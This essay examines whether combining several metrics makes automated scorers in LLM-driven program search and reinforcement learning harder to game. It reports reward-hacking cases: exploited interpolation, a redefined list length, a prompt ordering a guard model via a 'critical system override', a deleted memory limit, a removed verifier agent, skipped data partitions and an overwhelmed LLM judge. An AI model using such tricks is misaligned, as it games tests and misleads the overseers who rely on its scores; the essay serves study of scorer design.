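# Whether multiple independent metrics make automated scorers harder to game

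## How automated scorers steer program and prompt search

In evolutionary program search, a large language model writes many versions of a program, an automated procedure runs and rates each one, and the best-rated versions become the raw material for the next round. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lists early results that include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first advance on Strassen's algorithm in that setting in 56 years, and a more efficient scheduling method for Google's data centres. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing data, cutting variant detection errors (mistakes in spotting where one person's DNA differs from a reference) by 30%.

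Novikov and colleagues restrict the system to problems that a machine can grade, and the automatic grade keeps the language model's bad suggestions out of the next round. The search can therefore find and exploit a flaw in the grading. One common remedy is to require good results on several unrelated measures at once, such as correctness, speed, memory use and quality on unseen inputs. People who build these systems disagree about how much protection this provides.

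### The search loop

AlphaEvolve needs a description of the problem, an initial program, which may be crude, and a scorer. The scorer automatically rates each candidate (a program, prompt or answer submitted by the search), and its ratings determine which ones the search keeps. It is usually a Python function that returns one or more metrics, each a single number such as the candidate's run time or the share of tests it passes. Higher is better by convention, so designers flip the sign of any metric they want to minimise.

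Novikov and colleagues set out the loop in six lines of pseudocode, which amount to this:

1. The system draws a parent program from an archive of earlier candidates, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs and the instructions, usually with the programs' scores included.
3. The language model replies with an edit: a passage of code to find in the parent, and a passage to put in its place.
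4. The system applies the edit, which yields a new candidate.
5. The scorer runs the candidate and returns its metrics.
6. The candidate goes into the archive with its results, and the loop starts again.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only top-ranked correct programs return to the archive. The archive also preserves some variety so that one early success does not crowd out everything else. Island models keep several populations separate, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each of many types, which may differ in length or complexity. Later programs build on high-scoring candidates, whose code appears in the prompts for later rounds. If a trick produced a high score, the language model can copy and refine that trick.

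Search pressure is how hard a search optimises the score. The number of candidates is a rough measure of it, but can greatly understate the pressure on the scoring formula when each candidate is itself a search program. AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples from the language model, while its predecessor FunSearch, which optimised a single metric, used millions. However, in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly with search programs as candidates. Each program gets a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, in which it may try millions of constructions, and the scorer counts only the best one.

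Prompt optimisers work the same way, except that each candidate is a set of instructions for a language model, and the scorer measures how well the model performs with them. AlphaEvolve can also evolve part of its own instructions, using a separate database built like the one for programs.

### Goodhart's law and a better-than-possible score

Every scorer computes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that its designers want. An exploit is a candidate, or a trick within it, that raises the score without delivering that quality. Engineers often call this reward hacking.

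The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law now refers to any case where optimising a measure makes it less reliable as a measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also chooses large errors. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, an intervention to raise the proxy breaks its link with the goal. In the adversarial kind, an agent with different goals causes the collapse.

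The regressional mechanism is the mildest of these, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact metric. Suppose that true quality and measurement error are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread. A candidate that scores 4 then has an expected quality of only 2, and the expected shortfall grows in proportion to the score. That candidate is still expected to be better than average, whereas the other mechanisms can give high scores to candidates with no real quality.

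Georgiev and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve could recover a known result about graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of the pairs. Three points with an edge between every pair form a triangle. The result is a curve, which Alexander Razborov proved to be exact, showing how few triangles a large graph can have for a given share of all possible edges. Each candidate had to return 100 lists of numbers, each encoding a graph. The scorer calculated the edge density and triangle density of every graph, plotted the results as 100 points, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area meant a better score.

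The area soon came out smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which no set of graphs can achieve. The individual points were legitimate, but the straight lines between them caused the error. Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on such a part passes below the curve, through combinations of edges and triangles that no graph has. The search found a spacing of the points that cut off as much of the bulge as possible, even though the researchers had asked only for lists of real numbers and hadn't said what the lists were for. An exploit of this sort requires only feedback on which placements score better, not an understanding of what the scorer is meant to measure.

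The team closed the gap by improving the formula for its existing metric, without adding a second metric. The minimum triangle density never falls as edge density rises, and it grows at most three times as fast. So from each point the team drew a level line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and scored the area beneath all of these lines. No placement of points can push that area below the true area, and the search then converged on the correct curve.

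Something similar happened on the first problem the same team tried. The scorer estimated integrals numerically, and the search kept producing highly irregular functions that exploited the estimation method to earn impossibly high scores. Prompt search has the same problem. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote questions for the guards in a logic puzzle, with a cheap language model playing each guard and the average prize money as the score. The logically perfect strategy should have earned $110 every time, but it earned $83 because the guards made mistakes on its convoluted questions. Later candidates dropped the logic, announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned the full $110.

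In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and report that reward hacking was a frequent failure pattern. One participant found that a candidate program had defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scorer, but a scorer that calls a list's length function gets whatever number the candidate's code returns. The weak point in such cases is often the harness, the code that runs a candidate and records its results and timings, because it has to handle objects that the candidate made.

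The triangle case looks extremal in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because straight lines are a tolerable approximation for many spacings of the points but a bad one for the spacing that selection favours. The redefined list is harder to classify. Manheim and Garrabrant count direct manipulation of a metric as causal when the person who set the metric does it, and as adversarial when an agent with other goals does. A program that a language model wrote under selection is not clearly either of these.

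### Three candidates and four metrics

Suppose the task is to sort lists of numbers, and a scorer rates each candidate program from 0 to 1 on four metrics, with 1 always the best. A high memory score therefore means that the program uses little memory.

| Candidate | Tests passed | Speed | Memory | Held-out quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sorts the list honestly | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
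| B: hard-codes the test answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C: returns its input unchanged | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A is an ordinary sorting routine with a bug that affects one unseen list in ten. B stores the expected answer to every test and looks it up, which is fast but nearly useless on any other list. C leaves the list unchanged, which is correct whenever the list is already in order.

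Tests alone cannot separate A from B, because both score 1.00. Speed alone is worse. It ranks A last, behind B and C, which tie at 1.00, because skipping the work is faster than doing it. Memory has the same bias and ranks C first. Held-out quality, the share of right answers on inputs not used in the search, ranks A first. But it is not enough on its own, because once it decides which candidates survive, those inputs become part of the search, and the search can fit them too.

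A metric with a pass mark is a check that a candidate passes or fails. If the scorer requires 1.00 on the tests, A and B pass and C fails. B's result is a false pass, meaning that the check accepted a flawed candidate. Here, two checks are independent if a false pass on one doesn't make a false pass on the other more likely.

### Ways to combine metrics

A scorer with several metrics needs a rule for choosing between candidates. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for people who write AlphaEvolve scorers, covers the three usual rules.

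A weighted sum multiplies each metric by a fixed weight and adds the results. For metrics m₁ to mₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the score is

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ.

The guide recommends this as the simplest place to start, once the designer has scaled the metrics to a comparable range. It recommends sums over ratios because ratios are numerically unstable.

A gate gives a candidate no credit unless it passes a check, however good its other metrics are. With a pass mark c on the first metric, the score is some function of the remaining metrics when m₁ ≥ c, and a fixed failure value otherwise. The guide advises designers to use correctness as a gate. AlphaEvolve's "evaluation cascade" works similarly. It runs tests of increasing difficulty, and a candidate advances to the next stage only if its earlier results look promising.

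Pareto selection compares candidates without combining their metrics into a total score. It discards a candidate only if another does at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier, which has no internal ranking and requires no weights. When a scorer returns several named scores, AlphaEvolve maintains a Pareto frontier, also keeps the best program on each metric, and draws parents from across the different metrics.

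Designers can combine these rules, for example by requiring a candidate to pass a correctness check before it receives a weighted sum. They can also use a language model to score qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as a program's simplicity. An ensemble combines the scores that several models give the same candidate. Google Cloud advises against using a language model's raw grades as the live score, saying they are slow and noisy and tend to lead quickly to reward hacking.

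### Two answers and five questions

One view is that combining metrics makes a scorer harder to game, because a candidate that exploits one metric tends to score badly on another. B's stored answers pass the tests but fail on held-out lists, while C has the best speed but fails the tests. A successful exploit would have to score well on every metric at once, and such candidates should be rarer the less the metrics have in common.

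The opposing view is that a combined score is still a proxy subject to Goodhart's law, and that combining metrics creates ways to game the score that no single metric had. In a weighted sum, for example, which of two candidates scores higher can depend on the weights. Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that multiple metrics behave similarly to one, but they analyze only the single-metric case, so the footnote is weak evidence.

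The two answers divide on five questions:

1. Do different checks fail independently? Four checks that share a blind spot may protect little better than one.
2. Can a single exploit beat them together? A trick inside the harness might raise the correctness and speed figures in one move.
3. How does the scorer combine them? The same four numbers can lead to different survivors under a weighted sum, a gate and Pareto selection.
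4. How hard does the search push? Checks that stop every exploit among a hundred candidates may not do so among a hundred thousand.
5. What does no metric measure? A quality that appears in none of the metrics has no direct influence on what the search keeps, however many metrics there are.

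## The case that several unrelated checks block exploits

### The arithmetic of independent checks

Suppose a scorer applies three checks to every candidate, and each check wrongly passes 5% of flawed candidates. If the checks are independent, the share of flawed candidates that pass all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. A single check would have to make 400 times fewer mistakes than any of the three to do as well. The attraction of the remedy is that a team that can't build one nearly perfect test can often build three mediocre ones.

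Adding checks greatly reduces the share of flawed candidates that a search keeps. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 900 flawed and 100 sound, and that sound candidates always pass. One check lets 45 flawed candidates through, so almost a third of the candidates that pass are flawed. With three checks, the expected number of flawed candidates that pass drops to about 0.11.

Extra checks also reject some sound candidates. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of them, three independent checks reject about 14%. This is usually acceptable in program search, because replacing a lost candidate takes another call to the language model, whereas a candidate that wrongly passes can become a parent and spread its exploit to later candidates.

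The calculation assumes that the 5% rate holds for the candidates the search actually submits, which selection pushes towards flaws the checks overlook. It also assumes that false passes are independent. If the same 5% of flawed candidates passed every check, the second and third checks would add nothing. But dependence helps if flawed candidates that pass one check are especially likely to fail another. Fewer than one in 8,000 then passes all three, and a designer can choose metrics with this in mind.

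### Metrics that pull against each other

A counter-metric is a metric that a likely trick makes worse. For the sorting program that stores the test answers, the counter-metric is quality on held-out lists. To do well on both the tests and the held-out lists, the program would need a method that works on lists in general, which is what the designers wanted.

*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write software over long sessions, measures this conflict. The agents can see tests of individual features, but a hidden set of tests combines those features as a real user would. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests try three query commands separately, and the hidden tests include queries that use all three. The "reward hacking gap" is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Every model tested could get a top score on the visible tests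 in every task, so those tests could no longer separate good programs from bad ones.

A gap of this kind doesn't prove cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to hack rewards, warns that a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones for other reasons. One likely reason is an ordinary bug. The difference between a cheat and a bug matters when measuring how often models cheat, but much less in a search, where the scorer should reject both because neither program delivers the intended quality.

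Partial cheating is harder to catch. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that tempts coding agents to cheat, found that agents often mix a general algorithm with hacks, and that these mixtures pass many of the held-out tests. It therefore treats a program as suspect if it passes all the visible tests but fails even one held-out test. It also uses a language model as a judge and checks for edits to the test files. Humans review the programs these methods flag. *EvilGenie* considers it unlikely that many illegitimate programs could pass every test and also get past the judge. This applies the multiplication argument, but the supporting evidence is only a spot check of some unflagged programs.

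Designers can also build the conflict into a single set of tests. One task in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, is to write an interpreter, a program that runs code, for the language Lua. Lua's assert command should stop a program when a condition is false. An interpreter whose assert never fails could run every ordinary test program to the end, so the test set includes programs that must stop with an error. In a web layout task, one display setting is correct for most elements on a page. A program that always outputs that setting could earn a lot of partial credit, so the scorer gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are right.

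*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports an exploit that appeared during training. Its developers used their automatic verifier as the reward, and the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. The strings overwhelmed the language model that judged the answers, which then accepted wrong ones. In follow-up runs, the developers added a general check on style, which prevented further reward hacking even though training still rewarded any way around it. But they added the check after seeing the exploit, so the case is weaker evidence about whether added checks block exploits that nobody has noticed yet.

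Inspecting code gives a scorer evidence that running it doesn't. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a program search system in which a separate AI agent reads each candidate that passes the normal scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper then bars any candidate flagged as a hack from becoming a parent of later candidates. A table of stored answers may produce perfect test results but is easy to spot in the source code, so the two checks plausibly fail on different candidates.

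### Manheim's case for diversified metrics

David Manheim, who wrote the taxonomy of Goodhart effects with Scott Garrabrant, makes the general argument for using several metrics in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), which is mainly about universities, schools and companies. He observes that often no single measure both fits the goal and resists manipulation. Adding measures can then improve the whole system, even if each new one fits the goal less well than the first.

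Part of the benefit of using several metrics is that they cover more of what matters. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing, and the school has a reason to neglect them. Adding even a crude measure of time spent in art classes weakens the pressure to drop them. Similarly, in program search, a scorer that rewards only speed and correctness puts no pressure on the search to save memory.

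Manheim also argues that multiple metrics are harder to game because they usually call for different behaviour and so are partly in tension. This is the counter-metric argument applied to people. A mixture of measures also limits how far any one of them can distort the system. If one of five equally weighted metrics is badly flawed, exploiting that metric alone can gain at most a fifth of the total score.

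He concedes several drawbacks. More metrics make a system more complex, and the people it evaluates may not know what to focus on. Each new metric can be gamed, so the evaluator has to work out how and find a way to prevent it. Complexity may hide weaknesses from the designers as well as the participants. An earlier version of the paper, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), adds that the complexity that discourages gaming also makes it harder for honest participants to see how to do well.

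The most important concession is that adding metrics does not protect against a weakness they all share. Testing students in more subjects does not make the results more reliable if the students cheat on the tests, and it takes more class time. Similarly, held-out inputs give no protection in a program search if a candidate program can read the file of expected answers and the held-out answers are in that file.

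Some of these drawbacks matter less when the participant is a search algorithm. A search can't lose motivation or complain about confusing rules, although a muddled score can still slow it down. Auditing each metric remains just as much of a burden, because every new metric adds scoring code that might mishandle what a candidate returns. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people could game a metric before adopting it. *Multi-step SWE* did something close to this by attacking its own scorers with submissions designed to earn credit without doing the work.

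Manheim supports his case with reasoning and examples from institutions. He doesn't measure how much gaming falls when a designer adds a metric, so the argument needs evidence from actual searches.

### Exploits in the Berkeley systems study

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), in which Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley used program search on ten problems in computer systems research, such as scheduling cloud jobs and controlling network congestion. They tried the open-source frameworks OpenEvolve (which reimplements AlphaEvolve's main loop), GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. Each run used either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro for 100 iterations, and the team repeated each experiment three times. The search matched or beat the best human designs on several problems.

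Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to combine several signals in a scorer, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and to include adversarial tests. They also recommend penalizing the number of lines of code to discourage hard-coded solutions, since every stored answer makes the program longer. However, they didn't compare a scorer that uses one signal with one that uses several. Their advice is based on the exploits they ran into, which needed different remedies.

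The clearest case for an added metric involved a team of language model agents that write software together. The scorer counted failures of coordination, memory and the like, and gave a score of 1 / (1 + number of failures). The researchers ran three versions of a search for changes to the team that would raise this score, each allowing different kinds of changes. They separately measured how often the resulting teams completed programming tasks. The original team succeeded 40% of the time, and the first two versions raised that to 47% and 53%. The third version could change the number and types of agents, and it removed the agent that verified the others' work. With no verification there were no verification failures to count, but the success rate fell to 30%. If the scorer had included task success, this drop would have counted against the changed team.

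Another task involved large language models built from many smaller networks called experts, with each piece of text sent to only a few of them. Popular experts need several copies, and the program being scored has to spread these across graphics chips so that no chip has far more work than the others. One candidate program scored high on balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The scorer described in the study already took an equal average of two metrics, load balance and the program's own run time. Run time was a poor check on this trick because leaving out experts is unlikely to slow a placement program.

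The researchers fixed the problem by requiring every expert to have at least one replica. A metric for the share of experts in use would also have exposed the trick, but if the scorer had added it to a weighted sum, a candidate could still have dropped some experts in return for better balance, which the constraint doesn't allow.

In a third task, the program had to decide which graphics chips should host which language models without exceeding the chips' memory. The scorer again used more than one signal, combining correct execution with a measure of memory pressure. OpenEvolve let its language model rewrite the whole file, and the model deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The missing variable caused an error, which the new program caught and ignored. Any metric that relied on the deleted variable would have failed in the same way, so a further metric would have helped only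 if the scorer had measured memory use itself and compared it with its own copy of the limit.

In the last case, the program had to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud regions. The language model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a path. When it could rewrite the whole file, it produced a program that cut costs by 90% by skipping some partitions of the data. Adding a metric for the share of partitions that reach their destinations would easily expose this, because the share would fall below 100%.

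To prevent both the deleted limit and the skipped partitions, Cheng and colleagues suggest letting the language model edit only marked passages. It then cannot change anything outside them, such as a memory limit. They report that whole-file rewrites make reward hacking more frequent and more subtle, but they give no counts. They advise starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

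The Berkeley cases therefore only partly support combining independent metrics. Well-chosen metrics would have exposed the missing verification agent and the skipped partitions. But the researchers describe fixing the exploits with a hard constraint and limits on editing, and two of the exploits got past scorers that already combined metrics. Whether extra metrics block an exploit seems to depend on whether the exploit makes at least one of them worse, and whether the candidate can interfere with how the scorer measures it.

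### A test of composite rewards

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) reports a small training experiment that comes closer to a controlled comparison, using language models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. The usual method rewards a model when an automatic check confirms its final answer. The instructions also ask the model to reason in a marked section before answering, but it can get the reward without doing so. Some models state the answer in that section without any reasoning, and others put their reasoning outside it.

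Tarek and Beheshti added a penalty for each behaviour:

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × wrong structure.

The correctness term is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. A separate model detects early answers by comparing the meaning of the reasoning section with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. The structure penalty is a fixed amount that applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

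The experiment used two models with about 3 billion parameters each, which is very small by current standards. They were trained on 1,000 questions from medical licensing exams and tested on 200 questions from the same collection and 200 health questions from a different benchmark. The table compares models fine-tuned without the penalties to models trained with them. The hacking rate is the share of responses that show either behaviour.

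| Model | Test questions | Accuracy: without → with penalties | Hacking rate: without → with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same collection | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.23 → 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Different benchmark | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Same collection | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Different benchmark | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.32 → 0.36 |

The penalties clearly worked for Qwen. With 200 questions in each test, sampling error can't plausibly explain the fall in its hacking rate from 0.23 to 0.05, and accuracy didn't drop. Llama's results are much less convincing. Its hacking rate fell on familiar questions and rose slightly on unfamiliar ones, and both changes are small enough to be noise. Before any fine-tuning, Llama's hacking rate on the familiar questions was only 0.03, so the penalties had little to fix.

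The larger problem is that Tarek and Beheshti measured hacking with the same kinds of detector that set the penalties during training. A low hacking rate therefore shows that the model learned to avoid triggering the detectors, which it could do by reasoning properly or by revealing the answer in words that don't resemble the stock phrases. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it provides no evidence about tricks that neither penalty covers.

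Two further evaluations are inconclusive. In the first, fifteen people made 150 comparisons between responses from the penalised Llama model and the original Llama, which had no fine-tuning. They chose the penalised model's responses more than five times as often, but this preference may reflect the fine-tuning in general rather than the penalty. In the second, two language models judged responses to 50 questions, and their ratings of reward hacking barely correlated with each other.

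The experiment supports the narrow claim that a penalty aimed at a known trick can reduce that trick without reducing accuracy. A fair test of the broader claim would add checks during training and then look for exploits with a method not used in the reward.

### What secondary metrics do for AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues give another reason to use several metrics, unrelated to gaming. They report that even when only one metric matters, optimising for several often improves the result on that one. Their tentative explanation is that programs that do well on different metrics tend to have different structures, so when AlphaEvolve puts examples of them into the language model's prompts, the model generates a wider range of new programs. One of these may do very well on the metric of interest.

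The explanation is plausible, but the white paper presents no data for it. Its ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, test the evolutionary loop, the context in the prompts, the evolving instructions, whole-file evolution and the larger language model. None removes the secondary metrics, so the claim rests on the team's own experience.

Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, also recommends secondary metrics as an aid to search. Its example is a program that plays a game in a tournament. Many candidates win the same number of matches, so the search can't tell a near miss from a hopeless loser. The points scored within each match can break the ties:

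score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible).

The guide keeps the weight w below 1 so that an extra win always outranks any number of points. It warns that AlphaEvolve will optimize for points at the expense of wins if the weight is badly chosen, and calls this a reward hack. The secondary metric gives the search a finer signal, but it doesn't protect against cheating and needs its own safeguard.

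The two purposes can conflict. A search has to keep specialists, candidates that excel on one metric and may be poor on the rest, to benefit from variety. But to resist gaming, it has to discard candidates that score high on one metric by not doing the task. AlphaEvolve keeps the best program on each metric, so the sorting program that returns its input unchanged could stay in the archive because it uses the least memory, and its code could then appear in later prompts. A correctness gate would remove that program but might also remove an unfinished one with a useful idea.

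Splitting a score into more metrics can also make a search overfit its tests. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* warns that when a scorer reports separate results for five benchmarks, the search may overfit to some of them, and that reporting only their sum generalised better to unseen benchmarks. Separate scores for the same quality give the search more targets without adding unrelated checks.

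## The case that combined scores create new trade-offs to exploit

When a scorer adds its metrics together, a candidate that does badly on a counter-metric loses points but isn't rejected. It may gain more points on the other metrics than it loses, so gaming the scorer can still raise the total. The case against combined scores is that a search can find whichever metrics are easiest to improve and use those gains to offset damage elsewhere.

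Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, argue that each component a designer adds to a reward creates a new way to exploit it. They argue that sparse rewards, which judge only the finished answer, are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom, but they do not test this. They also observe that people who have to balance several goals mostly resort to fixed weighted sums.

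### Exchange rates in a weighted sum

Suppose a change to a candidate raises metric i by gᵢ, lowers metric j by lⱼ and leaves the other metrics alone. The weighted sum changes by wᵢgᵢ − wⱼlⱼ, so the change pays whenever

lⱼ < (wᵢ / wⱼ) × gᵢ.

In a weighted sum, a one-unit gain in metric i offsets a loss of wᵢ/wⱼ units in metric j, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the metrics' weights. If speed has a weight of 0.4 and held-out quality a weight of 0.1, a gain of 0.1 in speed offsets a loss of up to 0.4 in held-out quality. This rate is the same at every level, so no loss is too large for a big enough gain to offset. Units matter as much as weights. If a designer switches from runs per second to runs per minute and keeps the same weights, the speed figure is multiplied by 60, and the same speedup offsets a loss in quality 60 times as large.

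The three sorting programs show how much depends on the weights.

| Candidate | Equal weights | 0.3 tests, 0.4 speed, 0.2 memory, 0.1 held-out |
|---|---|---|
| A: sorts the list honestly | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| B: hard-codes the test answers | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| C: returns its input unchanged | 0.60 | 0.68 |

B beats A by 0.40 on speed and 0.30 on memory, but loses to it by 0.80 on held-out quality. With equal weights, A wins by 0.025. With the second set of weights, B gains 0.22 from speed and memory and loses 0.08 on quality, so it wins by 0.14 despite cheating. Someone who mainly wants fast code might well choose those weights. Putting more weight on the tests wouldn't help, because A and B both pass all of them.

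Each added metric shrank A's lead over B. With only tests and held-out quality, equally weighted, A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.55. Adding speed narrows this to 0.83 against 0.70, and adding memory narrows it to 0.775 against 0.75. A fifth metric on which B led by more than 0.10, such as start-up time, would put B, the cheat, ahead. Manheim argues that exploiting one of five equal metrics can gain at most a fifth of the score, but by the same arithmetic, failing completely on one lowers the score by at most a fifth.

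A translation experiment produced the same pattern. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of an automatic score for translation accuracy and a readability score designed for Japanese. One model learned to stop writing Japanese. It paraphrased a sentence in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The same base model, trained with a different method, produced a clumsy Japanese translation that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. Accuracy worked as a counter-metric, because the English text scored 0.12 lower on it. But the English text scored 0.59 higher on readability, so its total was 1.56, compared with 1.09 for the Japanese.

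### Google's advice to recalibrate

*Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists "greedy reward hacking" as the first risk. When the score is a weighted sum of three sub-scores, the search may find a way to raise one and ignore the other two. The guide recommends lowering that sub-score's weight, allowing two or three trial runs to get the weights right, and simulating a few scoring outcomes beforehand.

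For the sorting programs, a simulation shows that a small adjustment to the weights would fail. If the other three weights stay at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weight on speed has to fall from 0.4 to below 0.05 before A beats B, because B's memory advantage offsets most of its poor held-out quality. Raising the weight on held-out quality from 0.1 to just above 0.275 would also work. The designer can make either calculation only after finding or imagining B. Trial runs reveal only the tricks that a short search finds, and under each new set of weights some other trick may score highest.

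Penalties have the same weakness. If the score is a performance figure minus a weighted penalty for breaking a constraint, the search may favor solutions that break the constraint because their gain in performance exceeds the penalty. Google Cloud suggests raising the penalty substantially and, if that fails, telling the model in the problem description that solutions that break the constraint are invalid whatever they score. The instruction may make such solutions rarer, but it doesn't change their scores.

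### A fair trade in table reordering

Not every sacrifice of one metric for another is an exploit. One of the Berkeley tasks concerns databases that run a language model on every row of a table. The model can reuse earlier work when a row begins with the same text as the row before it, so a program that reorders rows and columns to create matching beginnings saves computation. The prefix hit rate is the share of the text that the model can reuse. Cheng and colleagues scored each reordering program by

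score = 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 / (1 + runtime).

They call this an equally weighted average, but hit rate has 19 times the weight of the runtime term, so "equally weighted" may refer to the five datasets.

The exchange rate changes with the runtime. Taking runtime in seconds, a small saving from a starting point of t seconds is worth 0.05/(1 + t)² of score per second, which buys

0.05 / (0.95 × (1 + t)²) ≈ 0.053 / (1 + t)²

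of hit rate. Around one second, the rate is 1.3 percentage points of hit rate per second saved. Around nine seconds, it is only 0.05 points. The runtime term can never exceed 0.05, so even a change from hopelessly slow to instantaneous buys at most 5.3 points.

OpenEvolve started from a published algorithm that had a good hit rate but spent a lot of time recounting values and recursively splitting the table. By iteration 32, the search had replaced the splitting with a quick rule that ordered columns by how often their values occurred, multiplied by the values' squared length. This was faster but grouped the rows less accurately. By iteration 72, the search had refined the rule and limited the sorting to the most informative columns, which improved the hit rate. By iteration 97, it had brought back some of the recursion for rows, while reusing stored counts and using faster array operations.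 The final program roughly matched the published algorithm's hit rate and ran about three times as fast.

Giving up some accuracy for speed at iteration 32 was legitimate because both measurements were accurate and the researchers wanted both qualities. The program did finish sooner, and it still had to keep every row and field. By contrast, the sorting program with stored answers is fast because it doesn't sort. The small weight on runtime also limited how much accuracy the search could give up for speed, and the large weight on hit rate rewarded it for recovering that accuracy.

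The weights may still have been wrong. Under the combined score, cutting the runtime from nine seconds to almost nothing would offset a loss of 4.7 points of hit rate. If the language model needs an hour to process the table, those 4.7 points probably matter more than nine seconds. Researchers often don't know the right weights. Cheng and colleagues report that they struggled to weigh load balance against runtime when placing experts on graphics chips. They suggest that future systems could show researchers pairs of solutions and infer the weights from their choices.

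### Different rewards that look the same

Most of the controlled evidence about summed scores comes from reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to adjust a language model's parameters instead of to choose among programs. Researchers call these scores rewards. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

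*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, examined what happens when developers add several rewards together before this calculation. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two answers in a group. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. Training therefore reinforces the answer that earns both rewards no more than the answer that earns only one.

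GDPO, the proposed alternative, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow as developers add rewards.

Calculating advantages separately for each reward doesn't restore every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that each total 1, where the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. They state that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel to zero. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that this happens in any group where every answer earns exactly one of two rewards. If the rewards are for correctness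 and brevity, the method then gives the same advantage to a right answer that is too long and a wrong one that is short.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend the analysis to rewards that can take any value, using image captions scored for correctness, completeness and language quality. They prove that when training adds the rewards first, it treats all combinations with the same total alike. An accurate caption with little detail can therefore count the same as a detailed one that is partly wrong. Any program search that ranks candidates by a weighted sum also treats candidates with the same total alike.

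GDPO helped modestly on the simplest task Liu and colleagues tried, teaching models to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less. With a simpler fix, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model produced no correctly formatted output.

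### Accuracy against length

Liu and colleagues then trained three models on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems with two competing rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The length reward was much easier to earn. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned almost all of it within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered with both methods, but it recovered further with GDPO, and with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

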